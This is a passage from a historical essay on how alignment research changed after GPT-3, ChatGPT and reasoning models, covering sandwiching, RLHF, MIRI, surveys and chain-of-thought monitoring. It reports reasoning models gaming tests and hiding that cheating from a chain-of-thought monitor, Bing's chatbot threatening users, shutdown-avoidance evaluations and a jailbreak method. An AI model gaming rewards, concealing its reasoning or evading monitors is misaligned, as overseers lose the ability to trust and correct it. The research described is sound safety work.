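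Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of text about illness, and it seemed able to give better advice than a person could get by asking strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it had learned to continue a document the way its likely author would, even if that author was a badly informed internet user, so it did less for patients than it could. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

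She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some relevant group of people at a particular task. The task also had to be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple rule could score the results. Go didn't qualify, even though DeepMind's programs played it better than any human, because its rules determine who wins and so gave the developers a reliable training signal. Medical advice has no such signal, and a model trained on laypeople's scores learns to give answers that satisfy them.

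Cotra thought this resembled the long-run problem closely enough to be good practice. In the end, people will want to supervise or justifiably trust systems that know more than anyone about almost everything. For GPT-3 that was true only of some people and some subjects, which meant that researchers could run an experiment with a check at the end. She called the design "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people:

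1. Researchers choose a task, such as medical advice, at which the model might do better than laypeople but worse than doctors.
2. Laypeople train the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise. They might split a question into easier parts, for example, or have the model explain its answers.
3. The doctors stay out of the training altogether, and so does any data from them.
4. Afterwards the researchers compare the laypeople's judgements, or the model's advice, with what the doctors would have said.

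If the laypeople come close to matching the doctors, the researchers have found a way to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors. There would be no experts to check the results against if a system surpassed everyone. Cotra hoped that a method that had worked on many subjects, and for supervisors of many skill levels, would keep working slightly beyond the level of the best human experts.

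She also argued that working on current models would give alignment researchers a feedback loop. Engineers usually make progress by building prototypes, seeing what breaks and trying again. Alignment researchers had seldom been able to do this, because the systems that worried them didn't exist. If many people worked on making current models as helpful as possible, they would be more likely to find serious problems while there was time to study them and models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. They would also develop tools and practical knowledge, and might discover or test a lasting solution.

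Cotra compared practical work on large models with conceptual research, work on small game worlds and mainstream machine-learning safety research. She supported all of these, but thought that work on large models could employ far more people. A good software engineer might retrain in 6 to 12 months, and the work could steadily make up perhaps 1 or 5 percent of all machine-learning activity. She admitted that her projects did little about a system that behaves well in training because it knows it is being trained. But she expected weaker forms of such deception to appear first, where researchers could study them. She also noted that only some of the conceptual work addressed the problem directly.

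Cotra's case depended on what researchers could now do, and it did not require AGI to be close. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that in 2020 her median date for AI that transforms the world was around 2050, and that she put the chance of it by 2036 at about 15 percent. She wrote that until 2019 or so, researchers had no access to models that could beat people at fuzzy tasks, and that they had largely formed their agendas by then. The 2019 date points to GPT-2's generation as much as to GPT-3.

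### The replies to Cotra

Cotra sent a draft to several researchers, including Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both at MIRI. She had expected a cold reception because of MIRI's reputation for pessimism, and was surprised by how much they liked it.

Yudkowsky liked the medical example for a different reason from Cotra's. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He wrote that everyone would die if developers understood AGI that poorly. He therefore had more hope for methods that examined a model's internals than for those that trained it from the outside. He advised Cotra to publicise the problem without committing people to her solution, saying that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work very well. He also warned against generalising from a successful sandwiching experiment, which might have worked only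 because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because its surroundings didn't change between training and testing. Still, he said MIRI might fund a proposal as good as OpenAI's recent work on summaries if nobody else did.

Hubinger agreed that understanding the insides of language models was the most valuable work of its kind, but worried that a practical goal would displace the research. He thought getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of medicine-specific work that taught people little about alignment. He preferred the goal of making GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that researchers would then correct falsehoods anyone could spot and neglect the cases where the model knew more than its users. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

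Wentworth raised a more basic objection, that people often can't tell whether an outcome is good, so a system trained on their approval learns to produce outcomes that look good. He thought any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback was doomed, and that such projects would still yield the most impressive demonstrations and attract the most investment, because their products had been optimised to impress people. He liked the sandwiching part of Cotra's proposal best, since the experts at the end could catch this kind of failure. Even so, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that a solution to sandwiching that carried over between subjects would require a major conceptual advance. He compared the problem to drafting a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice the two together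 do worse than an owner who is also a legal expert.

Cotra answered that hardly anyone had tried yet, so nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard. That was fair, but OpenAI had already seen a mild case of what Wentworth described. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on people's judgements of its summaries, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The raters liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb that copied sentences happened to satisfy.

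In another reply, a commenter argued that small artificial models were about as valuable as large real ones and much cheaper. Small models also make it easier to isolate a cause, whereas many things could explain a good result in an experiment on something as complicated as GPT-3. Cotra thought lessons from large models were more likely to hold for later systems. Another commenter feared that newcomers would all choose experimental work because it offered prestige, jobs and recognition from the rest of machine learning, and that the experiments would drift away from the original problem. The later growth in conference papers fits the prediction about newcomers well.

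Sandwiching caught on slowly. About 20 months after Cotra's post, a reader looked for studies that had tried it and found few apart from work by Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Many people were using RLHF to train language models, the kind of model Cotra recommended, for various tasks, but hardly anyone was deliberately withholding expert help to see whether supervision still worked.

### Companies and a funder take up language models

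In the same month as Cotra's post, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They defined a language agent as a system that acts only by producing text, and observed that safety researchers had paid more attention to systems that act in the world directly. An agent limited to text could still deceive or manipulate the people who read its output. Kenton and colleagues traced such behaviour to designers who accidentally specify the wrong thing, for instance by training a model on text that contains conduct they don't want it to copy. Badly specified goals were familiar from the gridworlds, which co-author Tom Everitt had also worked on.

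Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues at the company argued that language models were now capable enough for researchers to try to build a helpful, honest and harmless general assistant, and to learn about alignment by doing so. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their simplest method was to place sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's request. This improved behaviour more in larger models, without making them noticeably worse at other tasks. Several of the researchers, including Askell, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they were largely continuing their own work.

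On 28 October 2021, three weeks before OpenAI dropped its waiting list, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals that used deep learning, offering up to $1 million over as much as two years. It wanted work in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. These cover most of what Cotra, Yudkowsky and Hubinger had each wanted in March, and *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists Cotra as a co-author of the document on human feedback. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models and pointed applicants to free ones, including GPT-J, which had come from Gao's group.

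Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16.6 million in grants from the call for proposals, awarded in April 2022 to 24 recipients, nearly all at universities. Eight worked on truthfulness, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on another topic. Every applicant had to explain how the project would reduce the risk of people losing control to AI, so the funding gave academics who already studied language models a reason to connect their work to that risk.

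### RLHF before GPT-3

GPT-3 does not fully explain the turn to language models and human feedback, because the best-known product of that turn, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is older. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF on tasks that did not involve language. They trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of the agents' behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

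Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, using GPT-2. Their work came out eight months before the GPT-3 paper. They collected about 5,000 comparisons to change the style of the model's writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. They already said they wanted to bring safety methods closer to machines that talk with people. A second project, led by Christiano, used larger models and produced better summaries, and both Cotra and Yudkowsky praised it. It appeared in September 2020, too soon after GPT-3's release to be a reaction to it, although OpenAI's staff had known about GPT-3 before the public did.

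InstructGPT followed in January 2022. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the same method to GPT-3, using requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 130 times as large. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

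GPT-3 contributed a great deal to this last step. It was a model worth directing, and requests from its thousands of customers showed what people wanted from it and how often it failed them. But the method, the reason for using it and several of the people were already in place. Cotra guessed that without Christiano, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. If she was right, his long-standing agenda sped up this work by about a year without help from a model release.

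### MIRI's change of course

MIRI also changed direction in 2020, and the timing could mislead readers in a similar way. In December, MIRI (2020) announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. That research had looked for new foundations for building AI that would be easier to align than systems built with ordinary machine learning. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the leadership began looking for a new plan.

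The announcement doesn't mention GPT-3 or language models. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus, and that he couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor. MIRI was already disappointed with the concrete results by December 2019, half a year before GPT-3.

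GPT-3 could have had an indirect effect. Soares explained that work had gone too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be", and if GPT-3 had made AGI seem closer, it would have made slow progress harder to accept. MIRI kept most of its research private and may not have given all its reasons. But if its leaders had concluded from GPT-3 that the future lay with language models, they would probably have moved towards other groups' research on those models. Instead, they remained pessimistic about nearly all other proposals and expected their next directions to look unlike what was popular elsewhere. The public work they singled out that year was mathematical theory about agents. Not everyone at MIRI took this approach, as Hubinger was already studying proposals for aligning systems built by ordinary machine learning.

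There was a case for not redirecting safety research toward GPT-3. In the discussion of *Are we in an AI overhang*, a commenter imagined a small safety organisation that in 2010 had focused on the best AI designs of that year. Early results might have brought it talent and money, which it could have moved to deep learning once that took off. Or it might have tied itself to methods that looked ridiculous by 2015 and discredited the whole field of AI safety. In 2020 nobody could be sure which of these outcomes a focus on GPT-3 would lead to.

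### How much of the turn was due to GPT-3

GPT-3 was mostly responsible for the idea that a model may have far more knowledge than its answers show, and that drawing this knowledge out is an alignment problem. Wentworth and Cotra both built their arguments on this idea, which GPT-2 was too weak to illustrate vividly. EleutherAI's attempt to build an open equivalent was also a direct response to GPT-3. Without GPT-3, OpenAI researchers would almost certainly have continued their work on RLHF for language models with the next large model they had. GPT-3's size and customers probably sped up that work by a year or two, though nobody can measure this. Its influence on Open Philanthropy's call was somewhere between these cases. The call is hard to imagine in that form without models like GPT-3, but interpretability and human feedback were already established subjects, and interpretability didn't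 depend on language models.

Researchers changed their opinions before they changed their projects. In 2021, Rohin Shah was very sympathetic to Cotra's proposal. He was working on a benchmark to encourage such research and thought he might well start a project of that kind within two years, but he still considered his own conceptual work more important. Agent foundations research changed least. Open Philanthropy was still funding this older work in 2020 despite its interest in deep learning, and gave MIRI $4.38 million that year.

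Later work is hard to date because projects start some time after opinions change. Two-year grants that began in April 2022 would have paid for research until the spring of 2024, and the resulting papers would have appeared at the same conferences as the first work that ChatGPT inspired. Some of the papers that look like a response to ChatGPT therefore had funding seven months before it came out, though two dozen research groups can't account for the whole jump in safety papers in 2024.

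## What did ChatGPT change in 2023 and 2024?

ChatGPT was so similar to InstructGPT that alignment researchers should have learned very little about the technology from it. Yet in 2023 OpenAI founded a large new alignment team, the British government set up an institute to test AI models, and MIRI decided to put policy ahead of research. The number of safety papers then jumped in 2024. Much of what the field learned from ChatGPT seems to have been how the public, politicians and other scientists would react to a capable AI.

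### What a specialist could learn

*How did you update on AI safety in 2023* is an online discussion among people who follow AI risk closely. One contributor, who was about to join the British institute, wrote that only GPT-4's ability to handle images as well as text had really surprised them. Their forecast of when powerful AI would arrive hadn't changed, but their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from around 30 percent to around 25 percent, mainly because governments had begun to take AI seriously, which the contributor hadn't predicted.

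A second contributor did draw a technical lesson from ChatGPT, which had made them much more optimistic that RLHF could get an AI to behave reasonably in normal situations. This view has some merit, because InstructGPT had served developers, whereas ChatGPT was used by millions of people typing whatever they liked, and most of the time it responded reasonably. The contributor had also become more hopeful about experiments on real models and less hopeful about agent foundations.

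Someone else in the discussion warned against inferring too much from the finished product. They quoted Sherjil Ozair, who had worked on RLHF for Google's Gemini models at DeepMind and reported that larger models exploit the reward model more. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model, or the chatbot starts producing nonsense that scores well. Users never see that work, so a polite chatbot is evidence that a company managed to make it polite, but much weaker evidence of how hard this was or whether it will stay possible.

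The contributors are a few people who chose to write about their own opinions, a year after ChatGPT and nine months after GPT-4. They agree that the public reaction surprised them. The second contributor wrote that support from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had ended a private worry that the AI safety community might be cranks.

### Forecasts before and after the release

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers before and after ChatGPT's release. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 of them answered between June and August 2022. In October 2023 it ran a very similar survey, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the results of these two surveys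 and one from 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which full automation of all jobs has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who put that probability at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

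Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected date moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Grace and colleagues found the larger change statistically significant among the respondents for whom they tested it.

The dates are much less certain than they look in the table. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off where the average crossed 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought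 human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and their combined 50 percent date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined date was 34 years away. Respondents also expected all jobs to be automated about 70 years later than all tasks, although the two should be nearly the same thing.

Most of this doesn't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues processed both years in the same way. Even the 34-year figure is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. The four extra venues don't seem to explain the shift either, since their authors held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. However, researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

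Researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more worried about it. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. Support for more safety research rose by two percentage points, well within sampling error given that only 263 people answered that question in 2022. Concern about alignment itself did not visibly rise either. Both surveys summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2022, 58 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 54 percent in 2023. Respondents in both years did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

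This makes it hard to attribute the jump in safety papers to a wave of machine-learning researchers becoming convinced of the danger during 2023. The large rise in support for safety research, from 49 to 68 percent, had come between 2016 and the summer of 2022. But a few hundred people acting on a concern can change a field a great deal, and a survey of thousands might not detect them.

The surveys also do not isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because GPT-4, two widely signed open letters about AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation all came between them. Forecasts have kept changing since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, a panel of experts and practised forecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact.

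### What alignment researchers wanted to work on

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release, but two projects recorded their opinions afterwards. In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work such as retraining models and removing deception, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theory.

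They didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they believed their colleagues did. They predicted each other's favourite research topics quite accurately, so general ignorance of the field doesn't explain this misjudgment. People who expect AGI very soon may talk about it more.

AE Studio suspected that evaluations and interpretability were popular because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious results in the short term. That may be right, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons, and AE Studio has an interest in this explanation because it promotes neglected approaches that would mostly count as theory. The sample also makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds. Only about 40 percent of respondents had been in the field since before early 2022, and many of the rest can't have had a settled view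 of alignment research before ChatGPT came out.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be a larger version of the language models of the time, with some additions, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said researchers should focus on language models even if this forecast was wrong, because nobody can study a system that hasn't been invented yet. By that reasoning, a new model would be a reason to change projects even if it didn't change anyone's forecast.

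Daniel Filan, one of the four, thought the field might be repeating a mistake. He recalled that, not long before, many people had expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He guessed that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

The interviewees were most enthusiastic about interpretability, evaluations and governance, which is close to what AE Studio found. Several of them criticised MIRI, but the interviewer couldn't get anyone from MIRI to take part. So the apparent consensus leaves out the best-known group that drew the opposite conclusion from the events of 2023.

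### Attacks, safeguards and tests

Much of the growth in published work was in attacks on chat models, which are unusually convenient targets. The original GPT-3 would continue almost any text, so it had few restrictions to bypass. ChatGPT was trained to refuse some requests, so attackers could measure success by whether it refused. For example, an attack from August 2024 called ECLIPSE adds a string of text to a harmful request and uses a language model to improve the string. It succeeded 92 percent of the time on average against three freely available models and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT. Results like this lead developers to build new safeguards, which attackers then try to bypass.

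Jailbreaks test whether a model's safeguards hold, while evaluations of dangerous capabilities test how much harm the model could do if they failed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, test whether an early version could copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. The testers found that it couldn't do this effectively. This kind of test is useful only if the model might conceivably pass, so better models were a good reason to run more of them. But the Center had started this work before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

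*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of research on the limitations of large language models, gives the most detailed record of the change in subjects. Kostikova and colleagues collected almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, mostly preprints, with the rest from conferences on language processing and machine learning. A keyword search reduced these to 64,110, and a language model then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 on how far it dealt with limitations. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Kostikova and colleagues kept the 14,648 papers that scored at least 3.

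Among the preprints, the share of language-model papers about security risks, including jailbreaks, rose by 163 percent in 2023. The share about failures of alignment rose by 102 percent, and the share about hallucination, meaning invented facts, by 223 percent. Language-model research as a whole also grew rapidly, so the number of papers on each topic rose by even more.

But part of the increase came from a general boom in papers about what language models do badly. Within that literature, the share of preprints on security risks rose only from around 9 to 11 percent over the whole period. The share on alignment failures rose more, from a low point after 2022 to around 18 percent by 2025, while the share on bias and fairness fell from a peak of nearly 25 percent to about 13. The shares changed much less among peer-reviewed papers, where the upward trend in security risks wasn't statistically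 significant.

Kostikova and colleagues place the turning point in the second quarter of 2023. Before then, the topics' shares fluctuated from quarter to quarter. Afterwards, most levelled off or began to grow steadily, while the socially oriented topics started to decline. The timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT, since five to seven months is enough time to write a preprint, and conference papers followed in 2024, as would be expected. But they identified the date by looking at their graphs and didn't test for a break. Most topics had fewer than 100 preprints a quarter before that point, and shares based on small counts fluctuate more, so some of the later stability may only reflect the larger number of papers.

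Safety research was also growing within a field that was quickly turning to language models. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that the number of papers on "large language models" at ACL, the main conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, while the conference as a whole grew less than threefold.

### Superalignment and the UK institute

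OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said that such systems might arrive within the decade and that RLHF would not be enough for them. One outside estimate from that spring put the company's team for this problem at about seven people, out of some 400 staff.

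ChatGPT's release can explain the new team's size better than it can explain the team's research programme. OpenAI had published the programme's central idea of training AI systems to do alignment research in August 2022, three months before the release. By then it had also finished training GPT-4. Its researchers already knew what the next model could do, but they had badly underestimated how many people would want to use ChatGPT. The release brought the company money and public scrutiny, either of which could have made a large commitment to alignment more attractive.

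OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, but he did not say the research was failing.

The British government reacted more directly to the events of 2023. It announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April, with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's main job was to test new models for dangerous capabilities, and its declared purpose was to keep the country from being surprised by sudden advances in AI. (It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.)

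This gave evaluations prospective users, which most alignment research lacks. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, the contributor who had become more hopeful about RLHF was also more hopeful about evaluations, largely because governments and companies had been open to them. The contributor who was joining the institute thought that much of its value lay in helping the field of testing mature before anyone needed it. Neither reason depends on new findings about how language models work. Better tests are more useful than they were a year earlier if a government is now willing to act on the results.

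### MIRI turns to policy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It would continue some technical research, but with less hope that the results would come in time.

One reason Bourgon gave was that GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. This made it seem more plausible that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away.

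The other reasons concerned the public, and MIRI hadn't expected any of them at the start of 2023. In March, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and it was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. Hinton and Bengio spoke out about the risks of AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

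MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about government action, though it still considered success by either route very unlikely. ChatGPT contributed more to the second change than to the first. MIRI's leaders had already given up on their main research programme in 2020, and by late 2021 Yudkowsky was calling the situation incredibly grim. They had lacked an alternative until the public's reaction to ChatGPT and its successors gave them more hope for government action.

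One colleague at MIRI dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should concentrate on technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. A reader objected more harshly, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. The growth in safety papers gives no sign of such an effect on the field as a whole. That growth could more easily hide an effect on agent foundations, where MIRI had been the main employer and a few departures make a large difference.

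MIRI's change of course points to a bias in the publication data. Someone who concluded from ChatGPT that there was no time left for technical research would have stopped writing technical papers. The counts therefore include the people who stayed and the newcomers but miss those who left, which makes the field's response look more uniform than it was.

### Bing, GPT-4 and the years before ChatGPT

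ChatGPT had no major competitor for only about ten weeks. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, based on an early version of GPT-4. Within days users were publishing conversations in which it threatened them or declared its love for them. Meta released LLaMA to researchers later that month, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. A researcher who took up red-teaming that spring could have been reacting to any of these four releases. Bing's chatbot was arguably the best reason to take it up, because it was a commercial product that did things its developers didn't want. Kostikova and colleagues mention GPT-4, LLaMA and Google's PaLM, along with ChatGPT, as likely causes of the growth they observed.

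"The ChatGPT effect" is the combined effect of four months of releases, though it is reasonable to give ChatGPT credit for some of what followed, since its success encouraged competitors to rush out their own chatbots.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who has worked on alignment since well before GPT-3, dates the start of the change even earlier. He recalls that interest in alignment surged from 2020 because alignment methods made language models like GPT-3 useful. Most of the newcomers didn't engage seriously with the risk of extinction. For a while, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Then in 2021, and more so in 2022, established researchers began coming to Krueger with serious fears about extinction and asking what they should do.

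This account rests on Krueger's memory alone, and people worried about extinction had an obvious reason to seek him out. He also initiated the one-sentence statement of 2023, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his account is consistent with the surveys, in which most of the rise in support for safety research came before the summer of 2022. The surveys can't show whether it came in 2021 or in 2017.

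Krueger also remembers that the subject was still nearly taboo in those years, and that colleagues would hint at their concern to see how others reacted. If so, ChatGPT may have changed what researchers were willing to say in public. That would explain why safety papers multiplied while opinions about the risk barely moved, because researchers could admit to a worry in a confidential survey long before they could safely build a career on it.

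## What did the reasoning models of 2024 change?

Reasoning models gave alignment researchers a readable record of part of a frontier model's reasoning, and revived an old worry about reinforcement learning. In 2024, an annual list of research agendas credited only one person with work on reading or preserving chains of thought. In July 2025, ten months after OpenAI announced o1, 41 researchers, many of them senior people at rival companies, signed a paper calling for such work. The idea dates from 2022. By the end of 2026, chains of thought were becoming less informative.

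### Rewarding the answer and leaving the reasoning alone

Well before o1, people could get a chatbot to write out intermediate steps by asking it to think step by step, and its answers improved when it did. But RLHF had trained the chatbot to write text that raters liked. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the output, which limits how far anyone can trust them.

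Developers train reasoning models differently, by giving them problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programs that have to pass a set of tests. The model writes a chain of thought and then an answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole sequence more likely next time. Nobody grades the chain of thought itself, so it can contain things that would lower the model's score if they appeared in the answer, including a plan to cheat.

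When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that a hidden chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model, as long as the text was legible and reflected the real reasoning. The company said that for this to work, it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, and it adopted that as a policy. It gave three reasons for hiding the text from customers: monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage. Competitive advantage would have been reason enough, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's commitment to safety from the secrecy.

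In the same announcement, OpenAI said o1 resisted jailbreaks better because the company had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. That seems to require training the chain of thought to follow company policies, and OpenAI didn't explain how it could avoid doing so.

The secrecy also limited who could do the research. Outsiders needed a model whose full chain of thought they could read, and they got a good one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights. For most academics, R1 probably did more than o1 to make this research possible.

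### The return of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues listed it among their five problems in 2016, mainly with agents that learn by trial and error in mind. It persisted under RLHF, mostly as text that appealed to raters for the wrong reasons, such as summaries copied from the source. Reasoning models made it more conspicuous because automatic checks now supplied much of the reward, and a program could earn full marks by passing its tests without doing its job.

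When OpenAI launched o1, it mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in the model. Six months later, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described training a model of the same class as o1 on partly finished software projects, with instructions to make all the tests pass. During training, the model found two tricks that worked in nearly all the projects. Each became more common until staff noticed it and fixed the flaw that allowed it.

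The researchers had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, monitor the reasoning model for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because the reasoning model often wrote out its plan there, in phrases such as "Let's hack". People who worked on scalable oversight had long wanted a weak supervisor that could keep a stronger system in check, and GPT-4o did this while being cheap to run, at least on these tasks.

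OpenAI then tried to train the cheating away by lowering the reward whenever GPT-4o flagged the chain of thought. The model cheated less and finished more projects honestly. But it still cheated sometimes, and it no longer mentioned this in its chain of thought, so the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. The monitor could read only the chain of thought, and one that also read the code might have done better. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on chains of thought until they understood the effects.

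Reward hacking has since become a practical problem for people who test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to count cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. In one case, staff accidentally set an impossible test. The model's persistent attempts to get around it triggered a security alert but did no damage.

### Proposals from 2022 and 2023

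In April 2022, the nonprofit Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should build AI from steps that people can understand and supervise those steps directly, rather than train a whole system on its final results. For example, an AI business adviser trained on results would learn to recommend whatever decisions had correlated with high returns, while one trained on process would recommend decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, found sensible in advance. Ought preferred supervising process because it feared that a powerful system trained on results would find ways to game the measure.

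Four months later, Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing a language model by having it think out loud and reading what it writes, which is closer to today's agenda. She said researchers would first need tests of whether the written reasoning produced the answer, then models that passed those tests, and finally tools that scanned the reasoning for deception or attempts to gain power. She also warned that training a model against such tools could teach it to disguise its reasoning, which OpenAI observed in its experiment two and a half years later.

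Readers raised two objections that still matter. One thought an AI was most likely to do harm as a side effect, much as people drive species extinct by changing their habitat without thinking about them. An overseer would then find no bad intention in the AI's reasoning, and would have to foresee the damage without its help. Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent only the kind of harm that involves reasoning that people would object to. Another reader predicted that if developers rewarded correct conclusions, models would drift away from ordinary human language, because doing so would let them pack more information into each word.

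Lanham joined Anthropic and worked on the first condition. Researchers there cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't depended on the written steps. Lanham's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that whether models used their written reasoning depended on the task and the size of the model.

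DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 compared feedback on each step of a maths solution with feedback on the final answer alone. Ought had made a safety argument for feedback on steps, known as process supervision. People who were in the field at the time disagree about how widely researchers accepted that argument. Some remember a consensus, while others remember only five or ten enthusiasts among Google DeepMind's thousands of employees.

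o1 went against this advice, since the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models relies heavily on rewards for results. It worked very well, and the reasoning stayed mostly readable. Safety researchers then turned their recommendation round. In 2022 Ought had wanted people to supervise the steps, whereas in 2025 OpenAI wanted developers to leave the steps alone so that a monitor could learn something from them. Both positions aim at reasoning that people can check. They differ over whether training the reasoning directly makes it more trustworthy or only makes it look that way.

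### The position paper of July 2025

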